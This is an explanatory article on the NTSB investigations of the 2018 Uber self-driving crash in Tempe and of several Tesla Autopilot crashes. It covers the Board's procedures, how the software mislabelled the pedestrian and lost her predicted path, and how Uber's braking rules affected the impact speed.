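# The NTSB investigations of the 2018 Uber self-driving death and the Tesla Autopilot crashes

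## The safety board, the vehicles and the crashes

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, or the Board) is the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. Between 2016 and 2020 it investigated five crashes in which software was controlling the car. In the best known, on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The other four cars were Teslas running Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that Tesla sells to the public, and three of those crashes killed the driver. The Board reconstructed what the software in the Uber vehicle had computed during the last six seconds before impact, a level of detail that is rare in published accounts of language-model failures.

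### The Board

The Board dates from 1967. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because, according to Airways Magazine's *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work*, an investigation may have to examine the regulators themselves. The president appoints the Board's five members, with the Senate's consent, to five-year terms. The U.S. Code's *General organization* section allows no more than three members from one party and sets a quorum of three.

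The same section lets the president remove a member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection now looks weaker. Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* that the White House removed one member in May 2025 and another in March 2026. A retirement due on 2 October 2026 would leave the Board with the minimum number of members for a quorum unless a new member arrived first. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause, according to Newhouse (2026) in *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*. These events did not affect the five crash investigations, which the Board had finished years earlier, but anyone who proposes the Board as a model for other fields has to take them into account.

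The Board determines an accident's "probable cause", its formal statement of what brought the accident about, but does not assign fault or legal liability. Federal law also bars the use of any part of a Board accident report in a civil suit for damages over the same accident. The Board reprints this rule at the front of its Tempe report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). These limits let a company explain its machine to investigators without giving a plaintiff an official verdict to use in court, though the plaintiff may still demand the same logs from the company directly.

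The Board also cannot compel anyone to change anything. Sumwalt (2019), then the Board's chairman, stressed in *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to a Senate committee, that the Board is not a regulator and does not write operating standards or certify people or equipment. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, can set vehicle standards, investigate defects and seek recalls, but the Board can only recommend that it do so.

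### How an investigation runs

The law requires the Board to investigate every civil aircraft accident, but it chooses which road crashes to investigate. About 100 people a day died in US road crashes in 2018, too many for the Board to investigate with a staff of about 400 for all modes of transport. When it takes a case, it usually sends investigators within days. The Board heard of the Tempe crash the next morning and sent investigators to examine the road, the vehicle, Uber's operations, human performance and the onboard recorders. In the first Tesla case, a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, the Board learned of the crash only when NHTSA opened a defect investigation more than seven weeks later, according to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

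Once the Board launches an investigation, the U.S. Code gives it priority over those of other federal agencies. The exception is a suspected intentional crime, for which the Attorney General can give the FBI the lead. Other agencies may take part in the Board's fact-finding but not in determining the probable cause.

The Board then names parties, which are companies or agencies it admits to the investigation because they can supply facts and expertise. In Tempe these were Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, two Volvo companies and the Arizona Department of Transportation. NTSB's *The Party System* sets out the rules. Outside aviation, no one has a right to be a party. Parties may send technical specialists, who report to the Board, but not lawyers. The Board can also expel a party, as it did Tesla during the Mountain View investigation.

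Specialists from the Board and the parties work in groups, each on one subject. The chairman of each group writes a factual report, the parties in the group check it for accuracy, and the Board places it in the docket, the investigation's public file of reports and data. Sometimes the Board also holds a hearing, where witnesses testify under oath and answer questions from investigators, Board members and parties. A transcript usually goes into the docket, according to the NTSB.

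An obvious weakness of the party process is that the company that knows most about the machine also has the most to lose from the findings. RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, a review of the Board's aviation work, recommended strengthening the process. But when the software is proprietary, investigators probably could not manage without the maker's help. In Tempe, Uber supplied the recorded data and, when investigators asked, a playback of what the sensors had registered. The Board built its timeline of the crash from that material.

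The Board has the legal power to compel cooperation. Under the U.S. Code's *Inspections and autopsies* section, investigators may enter the accident site, inspect any record related to the investigation, including electronic records, and examine or test any vehicle. The Board alone decides how a test will be run and who may watch. It can also issue subpoenas, and if someone ignores one, the U.S. Code lets the Board go to a federal district court, which can punish continued refusal as contempt. The Board may publish trade secrets when health and safety require it, after giving the owner notice and a chance to comment.

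In May 2024, too late for the investigations of these five crashes, Congress gave the Board explicit authority to demand recorders, the information needed to read them, and design data from manufacturers and their suppliers. The investigators had only the Board's general powers. The new design-data clause covers what the Board needs for "independent physics-based simulations", which suits a brake or a wing, but it is not clear whether it would also cover the training data of a neural network.

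The parties stop taking part when analysis begins, though they may file their own proposed findings in the docket. Only Board staff determine the sequence of events and draft the report. For major cases, the five members then meet in public and vote on the probable cause, changes to the staff draft and the safety recommendations (*NTSB Post Accident Guidance*, 2024). In other cases, an office director can approve the report under delegated authority. NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives a target of 12 to 24 months for the whole process. The Williston investigation took 16 months and the Tempe investigation took 20.

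The Board can address recommendations to anyone, including regulators, states, manufacturers and trade associations. The Secretary of Transportation must answer those he or she receives in writing within 90 days, and may refuse them if the answer gives reasons. The Board publishes the answers and grades them. If a recipient declines to act, the Board may leave the recommendation marked "Open—Unacceptable Response" for years, which is about the strongest sanction it has.

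### From sensor to brake

Engineers of that period generally built driving software as a chain of steps, each working on the output of the one before. Uber's test vehicle is a good example because the Board described it in detail.

The Volvo sensed its surroundings with eight radars, eleven cameras and one roof-mounted lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. The lidar could detect objects a little over 100 metres away. At 45 mph, the highest speed Uber allowed in its Tempe tests, a car covers 100 metres in about five seconds, so every step after sensing had to happen within that time.

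Suppose a cyclist is riding ahead in the next lane. The sensors return points of reflected light, radar echoes and pixels, and the software first has to identify a cluster of these as an object. Classification gives the object a label, which in Uber's system could be vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". Tracking links the object to its earlier positions. The software uses this stored series of positions, called the tracking history, to estimate the cyclist's speed and direction.

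Path prediction estimates where the cyclist will go next. Uber's software combined the tracking history with a typical goal for each kind of object, so it normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Motion planning then chooses a speed and course that avoid the predicted paths, and the last step turns the plan into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. Many ordinary cars also have automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes by itself when it predicts an imminent collision and can work without the self-driving software.

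Some of these steps are learned and some are written by hand. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data. Classification is the standard example. Nobody can write rules that identify every bicycle from every angle in every light, so engineers show a neural network many labelled examples and adjust it until its labels are correct. Engineers usually also trained the part that finds objects in camera images. Tracking relied more on hand-written formulas for estimating motion, some of them far older than self-driving cars. Prediction could be learned or written by hand. Planning and braking were mostly written rules and numerical limits, such as the hardest braking the software may command.

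An engineer can read a written rule, see that it gives a bad result in some situation, and change it. A trained network has no equivalent rule to read, because its behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings that no person chose individually. Investigators can see from a log that the network labelled a cyclist as a vehicle at a given moment, but they may still not know why.

An error at one stage can also cause errors at later stages. If the label is wrong, the prediction may be wrong too, and the planner can then steer into someone even when it works as designed. To find out why a car did not brake, investigators generally have to start with the brakes and trace back through the earlier stages.

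### A supervised test vehicle and a car on sale

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a human drives and the system assists. A Level 2 system, also called partial automation, steers and controls speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road throughout and deal with whatever the system misses. From Level 3 up, the technology is called an automated driving system (ADS) and does all the driving, at least on certain roads or in certain weather. At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over when the system signals them to.

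Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages speed and following distance, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Uber's software was an automated driving system (ADS) still in development, and the NTSB judged that its developers were aiming for Level 4. The software would engage only on routes Uber had already mapped, but Sumwalt told the senators that Autopilot would work on any road with adequate lane markings.

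A Tesla driver was responsible for noticing a truck even with Autopilot on, whereas an ADS was meant to notice a pedestrian itself. In practice, Uber did not trust its unfinished system to drive unsupervised, so it put a paid operator behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The person in the driver's seat therefore had much the same task in all five crashes, watching a machine that seldom went wrong. People do this badly, and the Board calls the decline in their monitoring "automation complacency".

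### What counts as explaining a failure

A truck runs away on a long hill. It is true that the brakes failed, but that explains very little. In a truck's air brakes, compressed air pushes a rod, which forces brake shoes outwards against a drum. A hot drum expands, so the rod has to travel further to press the shoes as hard. A part called a slack adjuster takes up looseness in the linkage as the brake wears, but on this truck it has rusted solid. As the drums heat up on the descent, the rods reach the end of their travel before the shoes press properly, and the brakes lose force even though the driver is pressing hard on the pedal. With a working adjuster, the rods would have had travel to spare and the truck would have stopped.

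That is a mechanism-level explanation, which identifies the component and its state at each step of a failure, and what change would have altered the outcome. An investigator can check it by measuring the rod's travel on the wreck, or by fitting a good adjuster to a similar truck and repeating the descent. "The company neglected its maintenance" might be just as true of the same accident, and more useful to a safety manager, but an engineer would not know from it which part to look at.

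The Board's statements of probable cause often focus more on failures by people and organizations than on the mechanism of the crash. The statement for Tempe begins with the operator's failure to watch the road and goes on to Uber's weak safety culture. Most of the mechanism is described only in the factual chapters.

NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists recurring problems, including the lack of any requirement for cars to record how their automation was operating. So the Board's ability to reconstruct each crash depended heavily on what Uber or Tesla had chosen to log.

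### The five crashes

Report numbers beginning HAR belong to full highway accident reports, and those beginning HAB to shorter briefs.

| Place | Date | Vehicle | What it struck | Injury or death | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida | 7 May 2016 | Tesla Model S on Autopilot | Semitrailer turning across the road | Tesla driver died | HAR-17/02 |
| Culver City, California | 22 January 2018 | Tesla Model S on Autopilot | Stationary fire truck | No injuries | HAB-19/07 |
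| Tempe, Arizona | 18 March 2018 | Volvo XC90 with Uber's developmental ADS | Pedestrian pushing a bicycle | Pedestrian died | HAR-19/03 |
| Mountain View, California | 23 March 2018 | Tesla Model X on Autopilot | Crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier | Tesla driver died | HAR-20/01 |
| Delray Beach, Florida | 1 March 2019 | Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot | Semitrailer crossing the road | Tesla driver died | HAB-20/01 |

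## Tempe: how the software failed to predict the pedestrian's path

On the night of 18 March 2018, Uber's Volvo was driving north on Mill Avenue in Tempe at about 44 mph, in the right-hand of two through lanes. Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, had stepped off the median on the car's left and was walking her bicycle across the road. The road was dry and the street lights were on. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further north, at the next intersection. The software had been driving continuously for 19 minutes.

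The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away, and kept detecting her until the car hit her. The system logged no sensor faults. But the software never labelled her a pedestrian, and it did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact. For most of the time in between, it predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane.

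### From first detection to emergency

The timeline below covers those 4.4 seconds and follows the one in the NTSB's final report. Each row marks a change in the label or the predicted path, and both stayed the same until the next row. "Static" means the software expected the object to stay where it was. The left through lane is the one beside the Volvo's.

| Seconds before impact | Volvo's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | In the Volvo's path? |
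|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar) | None | No |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (by lidar) | Static | No |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (by lidar) | Static | No |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle (by lidar) | Along the left through lane | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other (by lidar) | Alternating between static and along the left through lane | No |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (by lidar) | Static | No |
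| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle (by lidar) | Along the left through lane | No |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other (by lidar) | Static | Partly |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle (by lidar) | Along the Volvo's own lane | Fully |

The radar detected Herzberg first, when she was about 10 feet from the median curb, and estimated her speed. But when the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object with no earlier positions and no known speed.

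By 3.9 seconds before impact, the label had stayed at "vehicle" for 0.3 seconds, giving the software a short history from which to predict a path. It predicted that the supposed vehicle would drive along the left through lane, which Herzberg was just entering on foot. Over the next second or so, the label switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times, according to the Board. After each switch, the software predicted that the object would stay still, and whenever the label held, it again predicted travel along the left through lane. Neither prediction crossed the Volvo's path, so the car drove on. It slowed slightly towards the end only because the software had planned a right turn at the next intersection.

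At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software changed Herzberg's label from "bicycle" to "other". She was now partly in the Volvo's lane, and the software planned to steer around her to the right. She was walking to the right, so the plan could work only if she stopped. The software assumed she already had. The plan stayed valid for two more readings.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software again classified Herzberg as a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the Volvo's lane. She was in fact crossing the road, and the software detected an emergency only because she was already in front of the car. The car could no longer steer past her, and the software held back the brakes for one second, as Uber had designed it to do.

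### How a label became a predicted path

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report in the docket, describes the rules behind these predictions. To predict an object's path, the software used the object's tracking history and a typical goal, both of which depended on how it had labeled the object.

When the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so just after a change the software could not work out how Herzberg was moving. It could still predict a path from the object's goal alone, and it did so 1.2 seconds before impact. At 4.2 and 2.6 seconds, it had a new label with a goal available ("vehicle" and then "bicycle"), but it predicted no movement. The Board does not explain the difference.

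The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" because it could not assume a usual direction of travel for an unknown object. It treated them as static and ignored them as obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. This is sensible for a traffic cone or a box in the next lane, but it meant that the software would not respond to a person walking towards the car's lane until she reached it.

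The software assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, just as it assigned none to an "other" object. But unlike with "other" objects, it could predict a pedestrian's path from the person's observed velocity, as long as it kept detecting the person and kept the label "pedestrian". It would therefore have had a fair chance of predicting Herzberg's path correctly if it had labeled her a pedestrian, and had almost no chance with the labels it gave her.

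Losing the history mattered most between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, when the label changed too often for a useful history to build up. But this cannot fully explain the wrong predictions, because they also occurred while the label was steady. The label stayed at "other" for one second from 5.2 seconds before impact, and at "bicycle" for 1.1 seconds from 2.6 seconds. Together, these two periods make up nearly half of the time between first detection and the emergency.

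While the software classified the pedestrian as "other", it failed to predict her path because it treated such objects as static regardless of how they had been moving. The failure is harder to explain while it classified her as a "bicycle". The software assigned a bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of riding along that lane, and a second of sideways movement was evidently not enough to change the prediction. The Board cautions that path prediction used many more factors than its timeline includes. Neither of its reports describes how the software weighed an object's history against its goal, so it is hard to know how much difference a longer history would have made.

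### Whether the software could handle jaywalkers

The Board opened the docket in early November 2019, two weeks before it voted on the probable cause. News reports tended to reduce the failure to the software's handling of jaywalkers. Beene and Levin (2019) wrote in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018 Wasn't Programmed to Spot Jaywalkers* that Uber had not programmed the car to recognize and react to people crossing outside a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety* made the stronger claim that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk.

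The software did not need a crosswalk to classify someone as a pedestrian, although the Board's own wording suggests it did. In both the automation report and the final report, the Board wrote that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian "because" she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. This wording confuses classifying an object with assigning it a goal. In the detailed description of the software, only the goal depends on crosswalks. The NTSB explains more clearly in its analysis chapter that the system could detect and identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking.

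The NTSB's automation report is also inconsistent about how the system first classified Herzberg. Its summary gives the classification as "other", but the timeline two pages earlier gives it as "vehicle", based on radar. Where the summary and the detailed description conflict, the detailed description is probably more reliable.

So the software could in principle predict that a pedestrian would cross in the middle of a block, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. How well this would have worked in practice is unclear. The Board wrote only that the software "might" predict such a crossing, and neither report describes a test of it. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the software was driving, but either the software or the operators may have handled those encounters.

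Giving pedestrians a crossing goal would not have helped Herzberg on its own, because the software labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. That change would have been the obvious repair if the problem had been that the software had no concept of jaywalking.

### What her positions alone would have predicted

A much simpler way to predict a path is to ignore the label, take two positions and extend the line through them. The calculation below uses the Board's measurements, but the arithmetic is this reference's own.

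The northbound road was 51 feet wide at the crash site. From right to left, it had a 4-foot bicycle lane, two through lanes of 13.6 feet each, and turning lanes that took up the remaining 19.8 feet. Measured from the median curb, the left through lane ran from about 20 to 33 feet, and the right through lane, which the Volvo was in, ran from about 33 to 47 feet.

Herzberg was about 10 feet from the median curb at 5.6 seconds. The Board puts her just inside the left through lane at 3.9 seconds, so about 19.8 feet out. Her speed across the road was therefore:

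(19.8 − 10) ÷ (5.6 − 3.9) = 9.8 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 5.8 feet per second

This is about 4 mph, a brisk walk. If she kept going at that speed for the remaining 3.9 seconds, her distance from the curb at the time of impact would be:

19.8 + (5.8 × 3.9) ≈ 42 feet

That is well inside the Volvo's lane. The car was about 243 feet from the point of impact when she reached the second of these positions, and the Board estimated that a driver who braked hard within the next 1.9 seconds could have stopped in time.

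Software could have made this prediction without having the exact time of impact. A car holding 44.8 mph covers 243 feet in about 3.7 seconds, and by then the same line puts Herzberg 41 feet out, which is also in the Volvo's lane.

The calculation assumes that she walked straight across the road at a constant speed, that the lane widths were the same along her whole path, and that both positions refer to the same part of her or her bicycle. The Board gives the first position only as "about 10 feet". An error of one foot either way would put the result between 40 and 45 feet, which is still in the lane.

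Two other facts in the NTSB's report fit the result. The line puts Herzberg about 34 feet out at 1.5 seconds, just over the edge of the Volvo's lane, and the timeline first places her partly in the car's path at that moment. At 42 feet she would have been about two feet to the right of the lane's centre. If the car was near the middle of its lane, that matches the damage to its front, which was slightly towards the passenger side.

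The calculation suggests that Herzberg's positions contained enough information to predict the crossing, and that the software was not making good use of it. It does not prove that Uber should have discarded its labels and predicted straight-line paths. The calculation uses two positions 1.7 seconds apart, chosen with hindsight. Over a tenth of a second Herzberg moved only about seven inches, and a small measuring error could have hidden that movement. Straight-line predictions also produce false alarms. A person walking towards the curb usually stops there, and a turning car can point briefly at another car without any danger.

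Safety engineers made a similar point within days of the docket's release. Peter Bernard Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, wrote to a system safety mailing list that software which restarts an object's trajectory each time it relabels the object cannot follow a rule like "whatever this is, we are going to hit it". He thought any decent process for identifying hazards would have flagged the problem. In a reply, *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* (Driscoll, 2019), Kevin Driscoll of Honeywell asked why developers cared so much about classification. He suggested that avoiding collisions requires only two categories, objects a car must not hit and objects it can, such as blown snow and plastic bags.

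This seems right for an object that is already in front of the car, but it works less well for one that might move there. A car must not hit a child or a mailbox at the side of the road, but only the child might run into the street, so a driver who sees a child slows down before the child moves. Labels help predict such movement. Uber's mistake was to make everything else depend on them, including the record of where the object had been.

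### Where the evidence came from

Almost everything known about the labels and predicted paths comes from Uber. Ensar Becic, an NTSB investigator, chaired the Board's automation group, whose only other members were one representative each from Uber and Volvo. Uber gave the group the playback, which showed the sensor data and the car's motion, and a summary of the events before the crash, with the time of detection, the labels and the predicted paths. The full dataset covered the car's 39 minutes on public roads that night and the preparations in Uber's garage.

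Investigators could check part of Uber's data against independent recordings from the Volvo's factory-fitted control modules, which covered 8 to 15 seconds around the impact, depending on the module. Most of the modules' data also appeared in Uber's logs, and the NTSB found that the two sources agreed about how the car had moved. But the modules did not record what Uber's software had computed. The module that would normally have logged Volvo's own collision-avoidance systems had no data on them because they were switched off.

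The video helps only with the end of the sequence. Herzberg becomes visible in recordings from two forward-facing cameras about two seconds before the impact, first her shoes and then the wheel rims of the bicycle. By then the software had already spent more than three seconds mislabelling her. The Board had to rely on Uber's logs for the labels. Uber had no obvious reason to invent a sequence that made its software look so bad, but investigators who depend on a company's data are less likely to notice if the company has left something out.

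The account also changed during the investigation. In early May 2018, Meyer (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn't Prevent the Deadly Arizona Pedestrian Crash*, relayed a report that Uber blamed the software that decides whether to avoid an object. Later that month, NTSB's *Preliminary Report* added that the software had classified the pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, with "varying expectations of future travel path". KQED, a public broadcaster in California, was among the outlets that reported this sequence.

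Several details in the NTSB's May 2018 report differ slightly from the final version. The NTSB first reported that the radar and lidar both registered Herzberg about 6 seconds before impact, but later revised this to 5.6 seconds for the radar and 5.2 for the lidar. It also changed the time at which the system recognised an emergency from 1.3 seconds before impact to 1.2, and Uber's threshold for emergency braking from 6.5 metres per second squared to 7. The NTSB had warned at the top of the May report that it might make corrections.

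More importantly, the preliminary account did not mention discarded tracking history or goals. A reader in 2018 could learn that the label had changed, but not why that would stop the car from predicting where a person was going. The explanation came out with the docket, about a year and a half later.

### The repair and Uber's simulation

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with different prediction software. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and based its predictions on all of those positions and the goals that suited the label. It could also assign a pedestrian outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road.

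When the Board's investigators asked Uber what difference its changes would have made in Tempe, Uber simulated the crash with a September 2018 version of the software. According to Uber, the new version detected Herzberg and labelled her a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, early enough to prevent the crash.

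The simulation is good evidence that the later software would have done better, but much weaker evidence that the new tracking rule was the reason. Keeping the history is most useful when the label keeps changing. In the simulation, the software had the right label at 4.5 seconds, and with a steady "pedestrian" label even the old rules might have predicted the crossing. The September version also contained changes that the Board does not describe. A run with the old classifier and only the tracking rule changed would have isolated the rule's effect, but neither report mentions one.

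It is not entirely clear what Uber simulated. The NTSB's automation report describes a simulation of the sensor data from the crash, while its final report describes a simulation of the circumstances, including the surroundings and the pedestrian's known positions. Replaying the recorded data would be the harder test, because the new software would have to interpret the same lidar returns that the old software had mislabelled. An artificial scene might be easier to classify. Uber ran the simulation itself and reported the result to the investigators.

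### What the Board did not explain

The Board never explains why the classifier labeled the same woman a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. Its reports give the time of each change and trace the effect on the predicted path, but they do not include the classifier's scores for the competing labels or describe the examples Uber used to train it.

The unusual outline of a person pushing a bicycle, with parts that resemble both a pedestrian and a cyclist, may have contributed to the labelling errors. It was also dark, and the recordings suggest that the cameras may have captured little useful detail until about two seconds before the impact. The timeline lists lidar as the source of every label after the first. The software combined lidar, radar and camera data in a way that prioritised some sources over others and gave more weight to recent detections, so a small change in the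 input might have been enough to change the label. Uber changed how it combined sensor data after the crash, which may be why the later version produced the correct label, but the Board does not describe that change in any detail.

The Board did not report testing any of these possibilities. At the meeting in November 2019, Sumwalt said that the system had "waffled" between labels (Transport Topics, 2019), which describes the pattern but not its cause. The NTSB came closest to explaining the cause in its analysis, where it remarked that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system.

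## Tempe: why the car did not brake

By 1.2 seconds before the impact, Uber's software had finally determined that Herzberg was in the car's path. She was about 22 metres (73 feet) ahead, and the car was travelling at 43.2 mph. The software still did not brake hard. The car had slowed to 39 mph when it hit her, mainly because it was preparing for a planned right turn.

The NTSB inspected the brakes after the crash and found no defects. The software restricted braking under rules and numerical limits that Uber had chosen, so this part of the failure is much easier to explain than the changing labels.

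### Uber's rules for an emergency

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or jerk above 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). Braking at 7 m/s² takes nearly 16 mph off a car's speed every second. It equals 0.71 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object. Jerk is how quickly the braking builds up or eases off, and passengers feel high jerk as a lurch. At 5 m/s³, a car takes 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to 7 m/s².

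Action suppression was one of four design choices that determined what the software did next. It was a one-second period in which the software held back braking while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second. Uber relied on the operator as its main protection in an emergency, yet the software did not alert her when suppression began. According to the NTSB, the alert came only after suppression ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, although IEEE Spectrum reported in November 2019 that it came at the start of suppression.

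Uber also capped the software's braking at 7 m/s², although the Tempe police calculated that the car could average 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that stretch of road. The separate jerk limit of 5 m/s³ controlled how quickly the braking could build up to that cap.

Finally, Uber designed the software not to brake hard when doing so would only soften an impact. When suppression ended, the software checked whether it could still avoid the collision within the braking cap and the jerk limit. If so, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

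Together, these rules rarely allowed emergency braking. A situation counted as an emergency only if the software could not avoid the collision within its limits. After another second of driving towards the obstacle, avoiding it would normally require even harder braking. The software could therefore brake hard after suppression only if the danger had eased. Otherwise, it gave an alert and slowed the car gently.

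The software followed these rules in Tempe, sounding the alert and planning a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which disengaged the software, and she braked 0.7 seconds after impact. Because of a slight communication delay in the system, the NTSB could not tell whether the slowdown had started before she took over.

### False alarms

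Uber told investigators that it had introduced action suppression because its unfinished software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist. Without suppression, the car might have made violent manoeuvres for no reason.

This was a safety concern. Ladkin, the professor who had criticised Uber's tracking rule on a safety mailing list, thought that sparing passengers a rough ride was a poor reason for the delay, but accepted that there were surely technical reasons. A car that often brakes hard where a human driver would not is likely to be hit from behind, and Uber's record is consistent with this. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test vehicles had 37 other crashes and incidents while the software was driving, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not say whether needless braking caused any of these.

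The NTSB accepted part of Uber's argument, writing in its final report that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre may be reasonable from a technical perspective, because developers expect errors in an unfinished system. It objected to Uber combining this suppression with a rule against braking to soften an impact. If the software is not going to brake, someone or something else has to, so the NTSB concluded that the risk depended on Uber's other safeguards. In Tempe the only one left was the operator, because Uber had switched off Volvo's braking system and, some months earlier, had stopped sending a second person in the car.

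Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, was harsher in 4brad's *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth*, calling a one-second delay far too long. He accepted that safety might require a cap on braking, but thought it "very dumb" not to brake at all when a situation needed harder braking than the cap permitted.

Templeton's objection seems right when the hazard is real, because some braking is almost always better than none. The best defence of Uber's rule is that an object that suddenly appears just in front of the car may be more likely to be a sensing error than one the software has followed for several seconds. Whether that justified the rule depends on how often such false alarms occurred, and the Board gives no figures.

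Engineers still face the same trade-off. The European Union has required automatic emergency braking on newly registered cars since July 2024, but *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) describes needless braking as a persistent problem that creates risk where there was no immediate hazard. Test engineers often have to rely on human judgment to decide whether braking was justified.

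*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) measures the trade-off between needless and missed braking for a backup brake that acts only when a hazard persists over consecutive sensor scans. In trials with objects crossing the car's path, the system braked in only 1.1% of the cases where braking was unnecessary, but it failed to brake in 24% of the collisions that braking could have avoided. Waiting for confirmation is therefore a normal part of such designs, although a few scans would usually take much less than the one second that Uber allowed.

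### How much difference braking could have made

News coverage of the docket gave a lot of attention to the one-second delay. This report's own calculation, below, uses the speeds the NTSB published to estimate how much each of Uber's choices contributed to the impact speed.

The car slowed from 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) to 40.5 mph during the one-second suppression period, then to about 39 mph in the remaining 0.2 seconds before impact. It covered about 18.7 metres in the first interval and 3.6 metres in the second, so it was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency.

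Suppose the car had braked at a steady 7 m/s² from that moment. The square of its speed at impact would be the square of its starting speed, minus twice the deceleration times the distance:

19.3² − (2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 60

The square root is about 7.8 metres per second, or 17 mph.

This assumes that the brakes reach 7 m/s² instantly, which Uber's jerk limit did not allow. With the limit, after *t* seconds the deceleration is 5*t* m/s², the speed is 19.3 − 2.5*t*² m/s, and the car has travelled 19.3*t* − 0.83*t*³ metres. The car reaches Herzberg after 1.24 seconds, travelling at 15.5 m/s, or about 35 mph. Its deceleration is then 6.2 m/s², below the 7 m/s² cap.

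Braking at the full 0.92 g, again with no limit on jerk, the car would need 19.3² ÷ (2 × 9.03), or about 20.6 metres, to stop. It would stop less than two metres short of the pedestrian.

The table compares these results with the actual crash. The row that keeps suppression assumes full braking from 40.5 mph over the last 3.6 metres. The calculated cases in which the car still hits her also assume that Uber had dropped its rule against braking to soften an impact.

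| Braking after the software recognised the emergency | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What the car did | 39 mph |
| One second of suppression, then 0.92 g at once | About 36 mph |
| No suppression, with the cap and the jerk limit | About 35 mph |
| No suppression, with the jerk limit but no cap | About 35 mph |
| No suppression, with the cap but no jerk limit | About 17 mph |
| No suppression, cap or jerk limit (0.92 g at once) | The car stops in time |

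Suppression was enough on its own to make a high-speed impact almost certain, because the car had hardly any distance left to brake when it ended. But removing only suppression would have helped little. The software still could not have avoided the collision within its limits, so the rule against braking to soften an impact would have prevented hard braking. The alert and the gentle slowdown would only have started a second earlier. Even if Uber had removed both suppression and that rule, the jerk limit would have kept the impact speed at about 35 mph.

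The jerk limit made the biggest difference once the software was free to brake, although it attracted less attention than the delay. The NTSB's short public summary mentions the rule against braking to soften an impact, but not suppression or the jerk limit.

The two limits also helped determine what counted as an emergency. Stopping within 22.3 metres takes a steady deceleration of 8.4 m/s², which is more than Uber allowed but less than the car could manage. If Uber had set its limits at the car's physical capability, the situation would not have counted as an emergency at that moment, and suppression would not have started.

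These figures are idealised. The NTSB gives times to a tenth of a second, so the distance could be off by about a metre, which would put the 17 mph result anywhere between 15 and 19 mph. Real brakes also take time to build up pressure. A delay of a tenth of a second would use up the margin in the last row of the table, and the car would hit her at low speed.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats Herzberg as standing still. A car braking at 7 m/s² would take about 0.4 seconds longer to reach her, enough time for her to walk another two and a half feet at the speed estimated from her earlier positions. That might have turned a direct hit into a glancing one, though it is hard to say whether she and the bicycle would have got clear.

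A 2018 estimate gave a higher impact speed. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop* quotes Todd Humphreys, who thought the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph in the 1.3 seconds that the preliminary report gave. Humphreys seems to have multiplied the deceleration by 1.3 seconds. But a braking car would have taken longer than that to reach Herzberg, so it would have braked for longer and hit her at less than 24 mph. Humphreys's conclusion that the lower speed would have given her a better chance of surviving still holds.

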